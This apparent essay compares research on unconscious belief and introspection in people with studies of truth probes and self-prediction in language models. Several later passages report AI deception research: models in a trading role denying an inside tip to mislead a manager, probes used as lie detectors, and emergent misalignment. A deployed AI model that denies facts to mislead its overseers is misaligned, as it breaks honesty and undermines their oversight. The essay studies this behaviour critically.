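Mele adds that even a response specific to one's own voice might not indicate a belief. The body may react at a lower threshold than conscious or unconscious recognition of the voice requires, in which case the response would show only a subdoxastic sensitivity. Partial belief, which Mele used to explain Edna's behaviour, could also explain the mismatch. A listener who is 40 per cent sure she is hearing herself may sweat a little and still answer "no".

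In a more recent experiment, described in PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self deception*, participants' skin conductance was highest when they actively deceived, lowest when they told the truth, and again in between when they were uncertain how well they had performed. The report treats the middle level as an unconscious trace of deception, but uncertainty alone would explain it just as well.

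Sackeim and Gur replied in their commentary on Mele that if bodily and behavioural signs can never count as evidence of belief, only self-report is left, and nobody could discover a belief that a person can't report. They are right that a ban on indirect evidence would settle the question by definition. But a critic can accept indirect evidence and still require more than a skin response. If the listener who denied that the voice was hers went on to correct a factual mistake the speaker made about her childhood, her behaviour would draw on the supposed belief in a way that sweating doesn't.

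An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984) illustrates how behaviour can mislead too. Participants held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told some of them that greater tolerance of pain indicated a healthy heart, told others the reverse, and repeated the test. Many participants shifted their tolerance in the favourable direction, but most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele replies that the behaviour requires only a wish for good news and a belief about what would count as good news. A person can act on both without any belief, conscious or unconscious, about what she is doing.

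### Explanations of one's own choices

Mele's participants don't know why they did what they did, and there is good evidence that this is common. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

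Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by observing what actually caused it. Their best evidence comes from an experiment with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. They gave 152 students the passage, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it made the passage more moving. Students whose version lacked the description predicted nearly the same effect as the others reported. Someone who had never read the description could therefore have supplied everything in the readers' reports.

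These reports are about causes, but a hidden belief is a state with a content. The shopper is wrong about why she prefers the pair on the right, but she knows that she prefers it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that people who cite the stockings as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are wrong about what introspection should be able to detect. A model that gives the wrong reason for its "yes" about the cake might still be able to report how it represents the statement.

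Some older studies that Nisbett and Wilson review come closer to showing a hidden state. Stuart Valins and Alice Ray (1967) played sounds to people who were afraid of snakes and told them they were hearing their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady when a picture of a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, but they didn't report being any less afraid. Their fear may have fallen without their noticing, or a single question about fear may have been too coarse to detect a small change.

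Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows how much people's reports depend on the question they are asked. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", and later asked them to name, for instance, a detergent. Learning the relevant pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when asked an open question about why they had given each answer, but about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect when asked about them specifically.

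That a third of the students reported an influence doesn't show that they were aware of it. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the word pair had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for one word, more than twice the estimated number reported an influence. Some denials were also correct, because if a cue raises the frequency of an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half the people who give that answer would have given it anyway.

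Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also say their studies can't show that people could never report such influences accurately. To test that, an experimenter would have to interrupt the process as it happened, tell people what to attend to, and coach them in introspection. Their findings therefore don't qualify for the strongest grade, "unreportable after training".

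### Predictions of one's own implicit attitudes

Many psychologists define implicit attitudes as attitudes outside conscious awareness. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which a person sorts pictures and words as fast as she can with two keys. In one round, pictures of young people share a key with pleasant words, and in another, pictures of old people do. If she is faster in the first round, her score indicates an implicit preference for the young. IAT scores often agree poorly with what people say about their attitudes, and researchers commonly took this as evidence that people don't know their implicit attitudes.

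Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) tested this by asking participants to predict their own results before taking IATs on five pairs of social groups. Participants were surprisingly accurate about which of their five scores would be higher and which lower. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, combined 17 exact replications that Hahn had conducted or closely supervised, and participants predicted the pattern of their scores accurately in all of them.

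The finding undercut the older argument because that argument had compared answers to two different questions. Someone asked "How do you feel about old people?" tends to think about old people and give the view she endorses, which is another case of transparency. She may know that her first reactions are less kind but not consider them part of her opinion. Hahn's question was about those reactions, so it could elicit what people had left out when answering the first question.

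People might predict their own scores accurately by inference, since anyone who knows which groups a society favours can guess the likely direction of a stranger's scores. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, tested this possibility with five tests of gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge explained part of the pattern, but participants' own predictions matched their scores significantly better than those of randomly chosen other participants did, and better than the typical pattern did. Rahmani Azad and colleagues took this as a sign of self-awareness.

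But a participant also knows facts about her own life that a random participant doesn't, such as where she grew up, whom she avoids on the train and what she openly says about the group in question. She could use these facts as evidence about herself, so her better predictions don't establish privileged access. Experiments in which language models predict their own behaviour have the same problem.

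Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi took up the question in large studies. Their 2023 paper investigated the mechanism and scope of people's predictions of their own implicit attitudes. *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, by Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, later removed the familiar clues by giving people new attitudes in the laboratory. The experiments pushed people's implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions, so a participant who could detect her implicit attitude directly should still have predicted it correctly, while one who inferred it from her explicit attitude would predict it incorrectly.

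Across four studies with 4,448 participants, people's predictions were either unrelated to their implicit attitudes or accurate only when their implicit and explicit attitudes agreed. Kurdi and colleagues conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that earlier participants had probably predicted theirs by inference. The 17 replications don't contradict this, because they all used well-known social groups, and people can infer their attitudes toward such groups. Perhaps an attitude someone has had for 20 years is easier to notice than one she acquired a few minutes ago. But given these results, an accurate prediction alone is poor evidence of privileged access.

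It's also unclear whether the IAT measures an attitude separate from the one people report. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites research suggesting that IAT scores and self-reports reflect the same underlying attitude. If so, the experiments may be better evidence of how people predict a test score than of a hidden state of mind.

### How a "no" can conceal information

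People who can predict the pattern of their scores often describe them too mildly. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, compared predictions about social groups with predictions about foods. Participants predicted the pattern about equally well in both, but they tended to call a social bias "mild" when they would call a food preference with the same score "moderate" or "strong". They seem to have had similar information in both cases, but to have needed more of it before using an unflattering word.

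Signal detection theory separates how much information a person has from how much she requires before she says "yes". Suppose a woman listens for a faint tone on 200 trials. The experimenter plays the tone on 100 signal trials and nothing on the other 100, the blank trials. She says "yes" on 10 signal trials, which count as hits, and on 2 blank trials, which count as false alarms.

She says "yes" five times as often when there is a tone, even though she misses 90 tones out of 100 and is right on only 108 of the 200 trials, or 54 per cent. If she had no information about the tones, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100.

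The theory assumes that each trial gives her some amount of evidence, which varies at random in a bell curve. The tone shifts the whole curve upwards, and she says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a fixed level, called her criterion. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. She has false alarms on 2 per cent of blank trials, so her criterion lies 2.05 standard deviations above the average blank trial. She has hits on 10 per cent of signal trials, so the same criterion lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average signal trial. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore about 2.05 − 1.28 = 0.77.

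A second formula measures how strict she is:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of 0 means that she leans towards neither answer. Hers is about 1.67, which is very strict. If she kept the same sensitivity but moved to a neutral criterion, she would say "yes" on about 65 signal trials and 35 blank ones. If the experimenter played her one interval with the tone and one without, and asked which contained the tone, she should be right about 71 per cent of the time, which is also her AUROC.

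With an even stricter criterion and the same d′, she would say "yes" about once in 100 signal trials and once in 1,000 blank ones. An experimenter who ran 100 of each would probably see at most one "yes" and conclude that she couldn't hear the tone. Researchers have found this kind of threshold error in a language model whose yes-or-no answers hid a well-ordered margin.

A shift in criterion could also explain Gur and Sackeim's second experiment. If failure made students less willing to say "that's me" and success made them more willing, those who had failed would miss their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded would more often claim other people's voices as their own. Their mood before the task would have changed what they were willing to say, without any belief having to become unconscious.

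Even when d′ is positive, a correct answer may not be an avowal. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain, can often guess correctly where a light is while insisting that they see nothing. Their guesses carry information, but they don't present those guesses as what they believe. A forced choice can therefore reveal information that a person has no sense of having. When she is free to answer "yes" or "no", she may leave out information that she would give if asked for her best guess. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by using both methods.

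### What a test of awareness has to detect

Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle argued in 1988 that a failure to report shows a lack of awareness only if the test is exhaustive, meaning that it detects everything relevant that the person is conscious of. Few tests can meet that standard. They suggested comparing a direct measure, in which the experimenter asks about the content, with an indirect one matched to it as closely as possible. If the indirect measure is still more sensitive, a weak question is a less likely explanation for the failure to report. In language models, a truth probe that reads thousands of finely graded numbers isn't well matched to a one-word answer.

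Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, applied similar standards to several areas of research. A good test of awareness should be reliable, cover the information that guides behaviour, take place during the behaviour or very soon after it, and provide the cues people need to retrieve what they know. They concluded that psychologists had greatly exaggerated the role of unconscious influences, partly because many of the tests did not meet these standards.

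In the Iowa gambling task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Early experimenters asked players broad questions about what they knew and felt about the game, and reported that players started to avoid the bad decks before they could say why. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) instead asked players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. They found that by the time players were choosing well, they could usually report enough to explain their choices.

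Sher and Winkielman (2014) dispute the general conclusion. They agree that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of what people can report. But they think the mind's organisation makes gaps between using information and reporting it likely, and that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for such gaps. In their reply, Shanks and Newell reject the assumption that decisions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. The dispute is partly about who has the burden of proof. It is hard to resolve because the case for unconsciousness depends on a null result, in which the test of awareness found nothing. Uhlmann points to this problem in the title of *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*.

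### Rules for claiming that a state is unavailable

Applied to the cake model, these studies suggest five rules.

1. **Identify the content first.** The researcher should try the probe on familiar falsehoods and obscure truths, and check whether what it detects affects tasks such as writing the oven code. Otherwise she doesn't know what the model is supposed to be failing to report.

2. **Ask for that content.** "Why did you say yes?" is a question about causes. She should ask for both a first-order and a second-order report of the content, while the relevant activations are still present.

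3. **Count false alarms and look below the threshold.** She needs trials on which the correct report is "no"; in experiments that plant a state in a model, these are called sham trials. She should also use graded answers or forced choices.

4. **Give an outsider the same evidence.** If another system can predict the report from the same prompts and answers, the report may rest on inference. An even better test, following Kurdi and colleagues, is to make the internal state and the outward clues point in opposite directions.

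5. **Show that the test could have succeeded.** Before treating silence as evidence, she should use the same questions on a state of similar strength that the model is known to be able to report. If the questions bring out that state and not the one about the cake, she can say that ordinary questions don't elicit it, though not that it is unreportable after training.

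## Studies that compare truth probes with a model's answers

Research on truth probes began as an attempt to catch errors. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect false statements, and Burns and colleagues found, without using any truth labels, directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. In 2024, Marks and Tegmark found evidence that models represent truth along a roughly linear direction. This work suggested that activations often carry information about truth, but it did not show whether a model could report that information. Later studies compared probes with answers, but many asked each question in only one form, so a gap between the two may mean only that the model did not state the content in that answer.

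### Answers that a model almost never gives

Orgad, Toker and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using the activations at the words that carry the answer, such as a name in the middle of a sentence. For some questions, the model consistently gave a wrong answer while the probe picked the right one, which they say "hints" that the model knows it. But Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues point out in *Inside-Out* (2025) that the probe was choosing among 30 answers the model had generated. The probe could pick the right answer only if the model had produced it at least once, so the model could still say the right answer even though it usually gave a wrong one.

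Gekhman and colleagues looked for answers that a model never generates. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain product. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. They scored every candidate in several ways. One score was the probability that the model would generate the answer. For another, they showed the model the candidate, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of the word "True". The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after it had read the question and the candidate together.

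The study defines a model's knowledge, relative to a scoring method, as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the method scores the correct answer higher. This is close to an AUROC for a single question. On average, the probe did 40 per cent better than the best score based on the model's output probabilities, but the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent if the model must also have given that answer a probability below 1 per cent.

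One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never generated "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first. But when the researchers asked Gemma to check that answer, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98. It gave "True" the same probability for the wrong answer "BMW Group", so the checking question elicited only part of the information the probe detected.

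Every model did better at checking answers than at generating them, for every type of question. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A woman who can't think of an actor's name may recognise it when a friend says it, and nobody would say she had been hiding an unconscious belief about the actor. A thousand failed attempts to produce an answer are much stronger evidence than a single failure, but they don't show that the content can't be elicited. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording for each question, to save computing time, and a question that asks the model to check an answer is as ordinary and sincere as any other.

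The probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have classified that answer and every other candidate as incorrect. Ranking an answer first is weaker than classifying it as true, so this ranking is weak evidence that Gemma believed Volvo Buses made the bus.

### A verdict lost at the last step

Gekhman and colleagues found that the model's output contains more information than its answers show. Villuri and colleagues measured how much more in a simpler task. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in 600 trials, and in another 600 they had made one change to the conclusion's meaning, for instance by turning "the application builds and the module is tested" into "the module builds and the application is tested". The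 model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time. Changing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference.

A linear probe on the same model's activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. The model's YES–NO margin, which requires no probe, had an AUROC of 0.887. Every margin was above zero, so the model always printed YES, but the margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions. On average they were 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change. In signal detection terms, the model had good sensitivity and an extremely lenient criterion.

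Villuri and colleagues corrected this by moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.93, so a trial with a margin of 2 now counts as a NO instead of a YES. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent on logical structures that they hadn't used to choose the threshold. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and this requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

Changes to the prompt also helped. With four worked examples, the model got 81.4 per cent right. The average margin moved almost exactly to zero, while the order of the trials stayed much the same, so the examples seem mainly to have shifted the threshold. When the model could reason at length before answering, it reached 90.2 per cent, about the same as the probe's 89.8 per cent. An ordinary change to the prompt was enough for the model to state most of the verdicts missing from its first set of answers.

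This model already answered YES nearly every time before any training on human preferences. Its lean towards YES therefore did not start as approval-seeking, although later training may have made it stronger.

Other failures that look like concealment also have mundane causes. Qwen3-8B did worse than the smaller 4B model when it could answer freely, partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The 4B model had a different problem when it had to answer "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that didn't. With one ordering of the options, its margin had an AUROC of only 0.03, so reversing the scores would give 0.97. The model had apparently attached the letters to the wrong verdicts. A researcher who compared only the letters with a probe would find almost total conflict, even though nothing was being concealed.

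### Miscalibrated, concealed and absent verdicts

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes that can lie behind answers that carry no information about the correct verdict.

| Regime | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the margin | What could correct the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Concealed | High | Near 0.5 | Only a method that uses the activations |
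| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, since no method has a verdict to recover |

In the miscalibrated regime, the model's output probabilities already reflect the content, and a better threshold or a few examples will bring it into the answer.

Only the concealed regime could support the second grade, "not elicitable". Even then, a margin near 0.5 shows only that the verdict doesn't reach the output for that question. Other wordings lead to different activations and margins, and the model might also reach the verdict by reasoning aloud. A researcher would have to find the same pattern across a wide range of sincere questions before saying that none elicits the content. She would then have to train the model to report it before saying anything about the strongest grade.

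No grade applies to the "absent" regime, because the researcher has no evidence that the model has any content to report. The grade "known only by inference" also has no matching regime, because an AUROC doesn't measure how a speaker learns of a state.

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated. Only the 0.076 difference between its probe and its margin might count as concealed, and that difference fell to 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. The largest gap came from a second task, in which the model had to say whether an ant following a list of moves on a grid would end at a given point. On short paths the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 and the margin 0.59. On longer paths both were close to guessing, at 0.58 and 0.54, which puts the longer paths in the absent regime. The largest gap therefore appeared where the model had only partly worked out the answer, which makes its estimate a poor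 candidate for a hidden belief.

The 4B model's mistakes on the logic task come closest to the cake case, because the model gave a definite wrong answer when a probe might have detected the right one. The model made 82 mistakes in 1,200 trials, and the probe was right on 63 per cent of them. But the probe also made mistakes, and its overall accuracy was 95.0 per cent against the model's 93.2. Those figures imply that the probe and the answer disagreed on about 80 trials, and that the answer was correct in about 30 of them. So when a probe and an answer conflict, it isn't safe to assume that the probe is right.

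All these results concern logical validity, which differs from factual belief. A person can see that a conclusion follows from some premises without believing the conclusion or the premises. The model also works out the verdict from a puzzle in the prompt, whereas it learned during training what temperature to bake a cake at. The study is therefore better evidence about how a yes-or-no answer can lose information than about what models believe. Its method still applies to factual questions, so anyone who wants to say that the cake model conceals its verdict should first check the margin behind its "yes".

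Probes also have more general weaknesses. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes generalised only between tasks that require similar skills, which is evidence against a single truth signal. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the logic task, a probe could still distinguish the altered conclusions from the others with an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered ones sounded implausible. When they had models write their own conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did.

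### Estimates in games and claims in character

Another way to test availability is to ask the model directly for the content that the probe reads. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this with three models of 20 to 70 billion parameters playing games with hidden information. In a form of poker, for example, the model had to work out an opponent's card from the betting. The researchers trained probes on the activations just before the model chose its move, and separately gave the model the same history and asked for its estimate. The probes were more accurate than the model's stated estimates for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was a secret word in a party game, where the model's stated guess was better and the researchers had to read the activations by a different method.

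Here the researchers did ask for the content, and the model's answers were still worse than the probe's. But the comparison was uneven, because the probe had learned from many games in which the researchers supplied the hidden fact, while the model had no such practice at estimating it from its activations. Reingold and Merikle's advice to match the direct and indirect measures applies here. The result shows that the model's answers to one direct question didn't include everything a trained probe could detect.

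The internal estimates also had little effect on play. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on them would have improved the payoff in about 95 per cent of games, and when they steered the activations towards a particular estimate, the model's moves changed only slightly. Dr. Androvna's belief that she is dying shows in her will and her letters, whereas these estimates have little influence on what the model says or does. By Stich's criteria, that makes them look more like subdoxastic states than unconscious beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues call them "internal beliefs" in the game-theoretic sense and say that they need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense.

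Role-play produces a much clearer conflict between a model's statements and a probe's readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, ten historical figures and five general types. A model playing Darwin might assert that light waves travel through the "luminiferous aether", a substance physicists no longer believe exists. The researchers used a probe to place such claims on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

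After fine-tuning on 300 answers given in character, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but the character's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards "true". The researchers also presented these claims as the model's own answers and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by them 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true claims that the character would have accepted. It often took the claim back while still speaking as the character. The model hadn't voiced the contrary content, but one mild challenge usually made it drop the false claim. Besides, claims made in a role aren't sincere avowals.

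Deeper training produced different results. Training a model on a written description of a character's outlook, and then on the character's reflections about itself, moved the false beliefs by 0.124, and the model then defended them 62 per cent of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, a broad turn towards malicious behaviour that can follow from narrow training, for example on bad medical advice. In the Llama version, false claims about historical atrocities moved by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time.

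The character-trained model defended its false claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, although its truth representation had moved less than half as far. This is the study's closest match to the pattern in avowal-gap accounts, where a speaker defends a claim while the probe still favors the opposite answer. But the model's prompt also told it to be the character, so it may have defended the claims as part of the role.

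### When the probe is also the test of sincerity

Some researchers also use truth probes to test whether a model is sincere. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters questions such as whether they were conscious or had subjective experiences. The models generally denied it. On 51 general questions, Qwen3-32B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.12 when the question was about itself and 0.97 when it was about humans. A probe on its activations gave 0.07 and 0.98. Because the probe results matched the denials, Kaiser and Enderby concluded that the models made them "in earnest".

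Kaiser and Enderby also checked that the probe's output could differ from the model's answers. Training encourages models to deny certain kinds of knowledge, such as how people fabricate academic papers that pass peer review. When Qwen3-32B denied having such knowledge, the probe gave "yes" a probability close to 1, and they took this as a sign that the denials were untruthful.

A researcher looking for lies can reasonably count an avowal of p as sincere only if the probe also reads p, but this criterion is circular as a test for unconscious belief. An avowal-gap theorist needs a case in which the avowal of p is sincere and the probe reads not-p. The criterion rules out any such case, because it counts the avowal as insincere whenever the probe reads not-p. If the cake model's "yes" conflicts with the probe, for example, the model is classified as lying.

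The assumption also enters through the probe's training. Kaiser and Enderby trained it partly on denials of knowledge about drugs, weapons and violent crime, where they assumed that the true answer was yes, and partly on prompts that ordered the model to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth. The probe thus learned to recognize conflicts between belief and answer from cases in which the model was, by assumption, either untruthful or following orders. They also tried two other kinds of probe, but trusted them less because their readings tended to follow the model's answers when it was under such orders. The probe they chose may be good at detecting what the model believes when its answer is forced. But its training included no examples of a model sincerely giving an answer that contradicts its belief, and nobody knows how to supply one.

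A conflict alone is not enough to identify its cause. Qwen's denial that it knows how to fabricate papers might be a lie or a trained reflex, or the model might treat "Do you have this knowledge?" as a request for the knowledge. An avowal-gap theorist could add unconscious belief as another possible explanation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling any answer as deceptive is difficult for a similar reason, because the label depends on a prior claim about what the model believes. They add that a prompt meant to make a model lie may sometimes change its belief, in which case the answer would be honest. Kaiser and Enderby say that a model can be truthful, in the sense of not lying, and still lack accurate knowledge of itself.

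Researchers can avoid this problem by judging sincerity on evidence that doesn't come from the probe. Gur and Sackeim at least had separate measures of whether their participants knew about their errors. With a model, a researcher could change what the listener knows, because a lie is useful only if the listener might believe it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, put two models in the role of a trading system that had acted on an inside tip, and measured how strongly they preferred to deny having received it. When the manager reading the answer didn't already know about the tip, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen.

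That pattern suggests that the model gave its answer partly to mislead the manager. If the cake model's "yes" stayed the same whether or not the listener had the recipe in front of him, there would be one less reason to call it insincere. The test needs several versions, because the effect in Gemma was 59 points with one framing of the question and only 8 with the opposite framing. A "yes" that never changes could also be a fixed habit like Qwen3-0.6B's, which is hardly sincere either. But the result wouldn't depend on the probe, so a model's avowal could at least count as sincere even when the probe's reading contradicted it.

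### States that the question creates

Even with a good test of sincerity, the researcher has to be sure that the question and the probe concern the same state. A question adds words to the prompt, and the model computes new activations for them, so its answer may describe a state that didn't exist before the question. People have a mild version of this problem, since a man who is asked whether he is worried about his cough may start to worry at that moment.

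Shkolnikov demonstrates the problem with a guessing game. He showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run had the same text and therefore the same activations, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the models named one even though they had not chosen any, and their answers across runs were spread over the ten options. When he instead told the models at the start that their secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, so they could keep a secret choice when there was one.

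The same doubt applies to the hidden-knowledge studies. Gekhman and colleagues took their probe's reading after the researchers had supplied the answer "Volvo Buses" and the model had read it. The reading shows that Gemma could assess that answer once it was supplied, but not that any state about Volvo Buses was present while Gemma was generating "BMW". In the strategic games, the probe read the activations before a move, while the stated estimate came from a different prompt. The estimate may have accurately described the model's state under that prompt and still differed from the probe's reading of the earlier state.

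Villuri and colleagues largely avoid this problem with their 4B and 8B models. They took the probe's reading at the last token of the prompt, where the model also computes its YES–NO margin, so both measures come from the same point. As a result, they could compare the probe only with a first-order answer about the conclusion, not with the model's self-reports.

The cake model might still have a lasting belief. Its weights store information about oven temperatures before anyone asks, much as a woman believes Paris is in France while thinking about lunch. But the probe reads activations, and a truth representation exists only while the model is running. Finding one after a particular prompt is weak evidence that it was there after a different prompt.

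A model can favour an answer before stating it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write several lines before giving a verdict. At each token, they calculated how strongly the model would favour one verdict over the other if it had to give one immediately. In their main tests, this preference settled on the final answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared.

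But the preference formed only after the question, and it matched the answer the model was going to give, whether or not that answer was true. In a harder version of the task, Zhang and colleagues found eight cases in which the model settled on a wrong answer early and then gave it. Such an early preference agrees with what the model later says, whereas a contrary belief has to conflict with it.

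Timing is hardest to control when the researcher wants a second-order report. Suppose she asks the cake model, "How did you represent that statement just now?" The model could in principle report what its earlier activations contained, because they are still in memory and the attention steps can draw on them. It could also assess the statement again and describe the result. Both methods would usually produce the same words. To tell them apart, she would have to change the earlier activations without changing the text and see whether the report changed too.

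## Studies in which models predict their own behaviour

Although a researcher has no easy way to check what a model reports about an earlier state, she can check its prediction of how it would answer a question by asking it that question. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used predictions of this kind to test for privileged access, and later studies have used, changed or criticised their test.

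### A model against an equally informed outsider

Each question in the test describes a prompt, and the model has to predict a property of the answer it would give. For instance, the model is told to suppose it was completing the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and to name the second character of its response. If it would have written "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". Predicting the whole response would be too easy, because the model could ignore the word "suppose" and just complete the phrase. In other questions, the model has to predict whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. It has to predict without first writing out any reasoning.

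When Llama 3.1 70B is the model to predict, the experiment runs as follows:

1. The researchers record how Llama answers a large number of prompts.
2. They fine-tune Llama on 30,000 hypothetical questions about itself, with the correct predictions.
3. They fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama. Because step 2 slightly changes Llama's answers, these examples describe Llama as it is after fine-tuning.
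4. They ask both models to predict Llama's answers on sets of prompts that neither saw in training.

Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. If both models relied only on the training examples, GPT-4o should do at least as well as Llama, since it is the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers more accurately (49.4 per cent) than a Llama model trained on them did (36.6 per cent). More examples didn't close the gap in predicting Llama, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off after about 10,000. The exception was GPT-3.5, whose advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

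Before models were trained to predict their own behaviour, they did about as well as if they had always guessed their own most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples was enough for them to report some of the information about their behaviour, so a researcher who had tested them only before training might have wrongly concluded that they couldn't access it.

Two further results suggest that the models had not just memorised facts about themselves. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, but the models' predictions also reflected how often they gave less likely ones. If a model names "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second character 70 per cent of the time. In such a test, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training reduced it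 only to 21.3. Binder and colleagues also changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of predictions. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

The effect disappeared on other tasks. Models could not beat the guessing baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. Training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge. The failure closest to the cake case came when a model had to predict whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5 per cent of the time after training, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5 per cent. So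 Llama had learned something about when it gives in, but another model could learn this too from the same record.

### Whether the advantage is only similarity

Llama may also predict its own behaviour well because no other model resembles it so closely. Similarly, a woman with no access to her sister's mind can often guess what her sister will order in a restaurant by thinking about what she herself would order, and she may do better than a stranger who has studied the sister's old bills.

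Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that takes this into account. They used 21 open models and gave them no special training. In the first experiment, the models compared two sentences that differ in a way that makes one of them ungrammatical, as "The cats sleep" differs from "The cats sleeps". The researchers measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

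Δ_direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which of two sentences was better English, and measured how much more probable it made one than the other. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated judgments should match those probabilities better than they match another model's, even when the two models are very similar. They therefore included closely related models, such as copies of one model that started training from different random numbers.

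Models judged grammar well by both methods, but the correlation between the two sets of preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The more alike two models were, the better the judgments of one tracked the probabilities of the other. Once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked another model's. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, had the same result. Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they trained their models to predict themselves and did not control for how similar the models were.

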